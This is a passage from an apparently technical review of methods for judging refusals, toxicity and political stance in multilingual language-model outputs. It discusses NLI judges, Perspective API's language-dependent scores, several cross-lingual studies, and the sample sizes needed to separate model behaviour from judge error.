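In ordinary XNLI training, both sentences of a pair are in the same language, so the model may never have seen a German response paired with an English hypothesis such as "The assistant declines to answer". Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, dealt with this by shuffling the translations, so that a Spanish premise might appear with an Arabic hypothesis. Some popular checkpoints were trained the same way. For these, an English hypothesis is a reasonable choice and keeps the wording the same for every language.

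A translated hypothesis matches ordinary XNLI training better, but translation also changes the wording. Yuzbashyan and colleagues found that scores depend heavily on wording, so "Der Assistent lehnt es ab zu antworten" may work better or worse than its English equivalent for reasons unrelated to meaning. Choosing between them requires testing both on labelled responses in that language.

### What labels in English and in the language add

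Goldzycher and colleagues tested NLI models on hate speech in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, with 0, 20, 200 or 2,000 labelled tweets in each language. They used the hypothesis "This text is hate speech." and trained ten models for each setting.

*Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) explains that English labels alone are not enough because a model trained only on English hate speech cannot learn the taboo expressions of another language. Its approach is to train a multilingual model first on English hate speech and then on a small number of labels in the target language.

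When Goldzycher and colleagues repeated those experiments, they got these macro F1 scores on tweets. "Direct" means a model for that language trained only on its labels, and "English first" means a multilingual model that had already learned from 20,000 English examples written to fool classifiers:

| Language | Direct, 20 labels | English first, 20 labels | Direct, 2,000 labels | English first, 2,000 labels |
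|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Portuguese | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Arabic | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

English training helped a lot with 20 labels and hardly at all with 2,000. In Hindi, neither method did well even with 2,000.

NLI training also produced large gains over direct training when labels were scarce. But it rarely beat training on English hate speech data, and combining the two gave results similar to the English training alone. NLI had a clear advantage only when the English data didn't match the test texts. In that case, extra hypotheses like those Goldzycher and Schneider designed, such as checks for a protected group or for counterspeech, gave better results than the English data.

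Training an NLI model on hate speech makes it specific to the one hypothesis used in training, so Goldzycher and colleagues had to score the extra hypotheses with an earlier version trained only on entailment.

More labels did not always help. On the Hindi version of HateCheck, the English-first model scored 0.57 after training on 20 labelled Hindi tweets but only 0.36 after 2,000. In Arabic, its score fell from 0.61 to 0.35. A classifier that called everything harmless would score about 0.24 if the share of hateful examples is about the same as in the English HateCheck. Training on more tweets apparently made the model miss much of the hate in HateCheck. For a study of chatbots, a few hundred labelled responses may therefore be more useful than thousands of labelled tweets in the same language.

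### Toxicity scores that depend on the language

Perspective covers 18 languages and Detoxify only seven, so Perspective became the usual choice for multilingual studies. However, the same score can mean different things in different languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in German and Italian, then translated them into English and scored them again:

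| Text | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| German tweets | 0.132 |
| The German tweets in English | 0.012 |
| Italian tweets | 0.026 |

In a sample of 10,000 tweets, Perspective scored the typical German tweet 0.085 higher than its English translation, and the typical Italian tweet 0.006 lower. Translation can lose swear words and slang, but this probably doesn't explain the German gap, because the same system translated the Italian tweets. The bias also affected high scores, so on average a moderator using Perspective would have removed four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

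A few exact values, identical to eight decimal places, also accounted for more than 10% of the German scores. Nogara and colleagues found no such spikes in other languages. They ruled out letters such as ä and ü as the cause, and classifiers trained on the words of the tweets couldn't predict which tweets would get the repeated scores. Plotting the scores in each language is a quick way to look for similar faults in any classifier.

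A possible explanation is that Perspective used one shared model for most languages but separate, smaller models for German and Portuguese, as Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. Nogara and colleagues cite a study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory in which German and Portuguese messages received higher toxicity scores than English ones. If Perspective produced those scores with its separate models, the difference may have come from the models rather than the people writing.

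Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) report results that fit the same pattern in *SynthDetoxM*. They had language models rewrite toxic sentences in four languages to remove the toxicity. The rewrites' average Perspective score was 0.147 in German, compared with 0.076 to 0.087 in French, Spanish and Russian. Bias in Perspective could explain the gap, but the German rewrites may also have been more toxic, since they contained more words from a list of toxic terms than the Spanish or Russian ones.

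Perspective can also score abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. At any usual threshold, Perspective would flag the English insult and miss the Hindi one, though one word is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Different classifiers can give the same sentence very different scores. Moskovskiy and colleagues list Russian sentences with scores from both Perspective and a classifier based on XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. A sentence meaning "Her hubby needs to be severely punished" scored 0.029 on Perspective and 0.988 on the other classifier. Moskovskiy and colleagues chose these sentences as examples for prompts, so the list doesn't show how often the two classifiers disagree.

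Perspective can still be useful within a single language. Nogara and colleagues cite a test on German Telegram messages in which its macro F1 was 70.5%, close to the 73.2% of a classifier built for those messages. It is therefore safer to compare two models' German responses than to compare one model's German and Italian responses.

### Translating before scoring

Translating responses into English lets a researcher use one judge and one threshold for every language. This probably works better for refusals than for toxicity, because "I can't help with that" has a plain equivalent in most languages, while an insult may depend on a word with no close match in English. Machine translation can also add or remove toxicity by mistake.

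Jain and colleagues measured how well translation preserves toxicity scores, though in the opposite direction. They translated toxic web texts into nine languages with little toxic text of their own, and found a correlation of 0.725 between the scores before and after. The correlation might be higher across ordinary text, because all the original texts were toxic and correlations tend to be lower when the scores cover a narrow range.

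However, a correlation can't detect a change that scales every score by the same factor. If translation halved every score, the correlation would still be 1, but far fewer texts would pass a threshold of 0.5. The check should therefore also compare the share of original texts above the threshold with the share of translations above it. People who know both languages can then read the cases where the original and the translation get different labels. Because the translation system affects the scores, a paper should give the system's name and version.

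### A benchmark that depends on its own judge

PolygloToxicityPrompts contains 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages. Earlier multilingual sets, including the human-translated RTP-LX, were translations of RealToxicityPrompts. Jain and colleagues argue that translated prompts can miss what is offensive in a particular culture, so they wanted text originally written in each language. They still had to translate about 70,000 prompts, because in nine languages fewer than one in 10,000 of the web texts they examined was toxic.

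Jain and colleagues tested 62 language models on a smaller version of their benchmark, with 5,000 prompts per language. Each model continued every prompt ten times, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity. Three multilingual model families had their lowest average toxicity scores in Russian and Dutch, and produced highly toxic text in Hindi and Czech. The researchers conclude that toxicity rises as the amount of available text in a language falls, and suggest that models have had too little training data and safety training in languages such as Hindi.

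The evidence that scores are higher in languages with less text is mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose from 0.197 in the languages with the most text to 0.207 in the middle group and 0.216 in those with the least. But across the same groups, the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more rose from 26.4% to 28.7%, then fell to 27.1%.

Perspective's language bias could affect these results in two ways, because Perspective both scored the continuations and helped to choose the prompts. Jain and colleagues took equal numbers of texts from each quarter of Perspective's score range in every language. If Perspective scores German too high, a German text with a score of 0.8 will tend to be milder than a Russian one with the same score, so the German prompts will provoke less toxicity. If it scores Hindi too low, the Hindi prompts in the top quarter will be harsher than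 those in other languages, which could partly explain the high toxicity in Hindi. Only human labels in each language could separate these effects from the models' behaviour.

### Refusals in Chinese

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, asked four Chinese models to comment on 240 social groups while playing different characters. They collected more than 1.4 million responses and compared two refusal judges, a list of Chinese phrases and a Chinese BERT model fine-tuned on 1,200 of Qwen's responses, which three people had labelled. The BERT model was 91.7% accurate on a test set of 240 responses, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

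The phrase list flagged 24.5% of Qwen's responses as refusals, and BERT flagged 29.5%. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses that only BERT had flagged and found that 98 were refusals, so the phrase list missed many refusals. But they did not check responses that only the list had flagged, so the comparison doesn't show how many refusals BERT missed.

The definition of refusal also differed between the annotators and the phrase list. The annotators counted a response as a refusal if it did not evaluate the social group, so an evasive answer would count even if it didn't decline. The phrase list includes the Chinese words for "discriminate" and "stereotype". The paper's methods section describes a search at the start of each response, while the appendix describes a search of the whole text. If the whole text was searched, a response that says rural people face discrimination would count as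 a refusal.

Liu and colleagues then used the BERT model on all four chatbots, although it was trained only on Qwen's responses. They acknowledge that it may be less sensitive to the way other models refuse. In one test, the refusal rate started at about 30% for Qwen and 7% for DeepSeek. For judge error alone to explain that gap, BERT would have to detect about four times as large a share of Qwen's refusals as of DeepSeek's. This is unlikely, but only labelled DeepSeek responses could rule it out. Judge error could much more easily explain smaller gaps between models.

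Their rule for combining responses also affects the refusal and toxicity results. They sent each prompt three times and counted it as refused only if all three responses were refusals. If a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, it will refuse three times in a row only 51% of the time. For toxicity, they took the highest Perspective score among the responses that were not refusals. If two of the three responses are refusals, only one score remains, so the highest score tends to be lower.

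The paper also compared toxicity with and without a character by dividing the score with a character by the score without one. For the model Ernie, one combination had a median ratio above 40. Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, so at least half of the scores without a character must have been below 0.025. When scores are that low, a tiny error in Perspective's Chinese scores can greatly change the ratio.

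Moskovskiy and colleagues trained a multilingual refusal classifier without human labels, using answers and refusals written by two language models. They instructed the models to refuse politely and explain why. A classifier trained on these refusals may miss short or blunt ones, so it needs testing on real refusals in each language.

### Refusals, toxicity and sentiment in Japanese

Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts*, combined 301 social groups with 12 Japanese templates, such as "Why are [group] so". They asked three models for ten options per prompt and sorted the responses into invalid, refusal and valid. They then calculated three scores:

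refusal rate = refusals / (refusals + valid responses)

toxicity of a response = highest Perspective score among its options

sentiment of a response = (positive options − negative options) / all options

If a response has four options with toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.45, its toxicity is the highest score, 0.45. Its sentiment is an average over all four options, so if a Japanese BERT classifier labels two positive, one neutral and one negative, the sentiment is (2 − 1)/4, or 0.25.

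A phrase list gave refusal rates of 29.3% for Qwen, 12.2% for Google's Gemma and 0.3% for the Japanese model LLM-jp. The researchers checked 100 responses from each model by hand and found no mistakes in the three categories. For LLM-jp, finding no mistakes in 100 responses is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, so its true refusal rate could be ten times the reported rate, which would still be well below Gemma's. LLM-jp also produced 80 invalid responses, which the refusal rate formula leaves out. Counting them all as refusals would raise its rate to about 2.5%.

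The ranking of the three models is therefore fairly certain. The toxicity and sentiment results are less certain because the check of 300 responses did not cover those scores. However, all three models responded in Japanese, so a bias that affects all Japanese text equally would not change their order.

Rates from different studies are much harder to compare. Qwen's refusal rate was 29.5% in the Chinese study and 29.3% in the Japanese one, but the studies used different versions of Qwen, different prompts and different judges, so the similar rates are not evidence that Qwen is equally cautious in both languages.

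Nakanishi and colleagues also note that Japanese typically needs about twice as many tokens as English. If that is true of a judge's tokenizer, a 512-token limit covers about half as much of a Japanese response as of an English one. A character limit has the opposite effect, because a few hundred Japanese characters can express far more than the same number of English letters.

### A stance judge in five Pakistani languages

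In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) translated the 62 statements of the Political Compass test into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi and collected responses from 13 models. They then used a multilingual NLI model, *mDeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-xnli*, to classify the responses as "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree".

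They multiplied the judge's confidence in the winning label by 10 for the strong labels and 5 for the others, with a minus sign for disagreement, so "strongly disagree" with a confidence of 0.86 scores −8.6. The score therefore depends on the judge's confidence in each language. If the judge labels the same opinion "strongly disagree" with a confidence of 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Sindhi, the scores will be −9 and −5, and the model will look more moderate in Sindhi although its opinion is the same.

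The judge was indeed less confident outside English. These are the shares of Mistral-7B's 62 responses for which it had low confidence:

| English | Balochi | Urdu | Punjabi | Pashto | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 27% | 39% | 39% | 55% | 58% |

Some figures in the same results should be treated with caution, because the English ones for Gemini and DeepSeek are almost all identical. The judge's confidence is also a poor measure of its accuracy. Of the five Pakistani languages, only Urdu is in the XNLI dataset, yet the judge gave the fewest low-confidence labels in Balochi, which probably has the least training text.

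The human checks in the study don't show how accurate the judge was, because neither compared its stance labels with human ones in any of the five languages. Three native speakers per language checked the translated statements, with a kappa of 0.99, and annotators checked the language and meaning of generated news headlines. Nadeem and colleagues chose this judge because it did better than two alternatives in pilot tests, and they acknowledge that XNLI may bias it towards Western ways of expressing disagreement. The paper is inconsistent about whether they fine-tuned the judge on translated statements or used it zero-shot.

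They report that GPT models shift from libertarian-left positions in English to authoritarian-left ones in Pakistani languages. The shift may be real, but a judge that misclassifies disagreement in some languages could produce a similar one. Their judge, like the one Feng and colleagues used, also had no neutral label, so it had to assign a side to responses that took none. If models give more evasive answers in some languages, this would affect the scores for those languages most.

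### Separating the model from the judge

A gap between two languages may come from the model, the judge or both. Suppose a judge detects refusals well in English but often misses them in Urdu:

| | True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 95% | 98% | 20.6% |
| Urdu, same behaviour | 20% | 60% | 98% | 13.6% |
| Urdu, more refusals | 30% | 60% | 98% | 19.4% |

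In the second row, the model seems less cautious in Urdu although it behaves the same as in English. In the third, it refuses far more often in Urdu, but its observed refusal rate is slightly lower than in English.

As with comparisons between models, telling these cases apart requires a random sample of human labels for each language and a separate correction for each rate. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend reporting a toxicity tool's performance for every language it supports.

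Comparing two languages takes more labels than estimating the rate in one, because both estimates are uncertain. In the earlier PPI example, 200 labels gave a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. With 200 labels in each language and similar errors, the margin for the difference between their rates is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 380 labels per language.

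The human labels must also mean the same thing in each language. If one team labels the English responses and another labels the Urdu ones, a difference in strictness between the teams will look like a difference between the languages. Having some bilingual people label responses in both languages helps detect this.

A parallel test can show whether the judge treats the languages differently. Translators put English responses into Urdu, and bilingual readers confirm that each one is still a refusal or still an answer. The judge then scores both versions. If it gives the two versions different labels in 40 of 200 pairs, the language or the translation must be responsible, since the content is the same. The random samples are still needed, because models may phrase refusals differently when they write in Urdu themselves.

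The labelling rule should also cover responses in the wrong language. Under 5% of the responses in the Chinese study were not in Chinese, and Liu and colleagues translated them before scoring. Nakanishi and colleagues excluded 12 responses that were not in Japanese. These numbers are small, but if a model often switches to English to refuse, a language filter would remove many of its refusals, and a phrase list in the local language would miss them.
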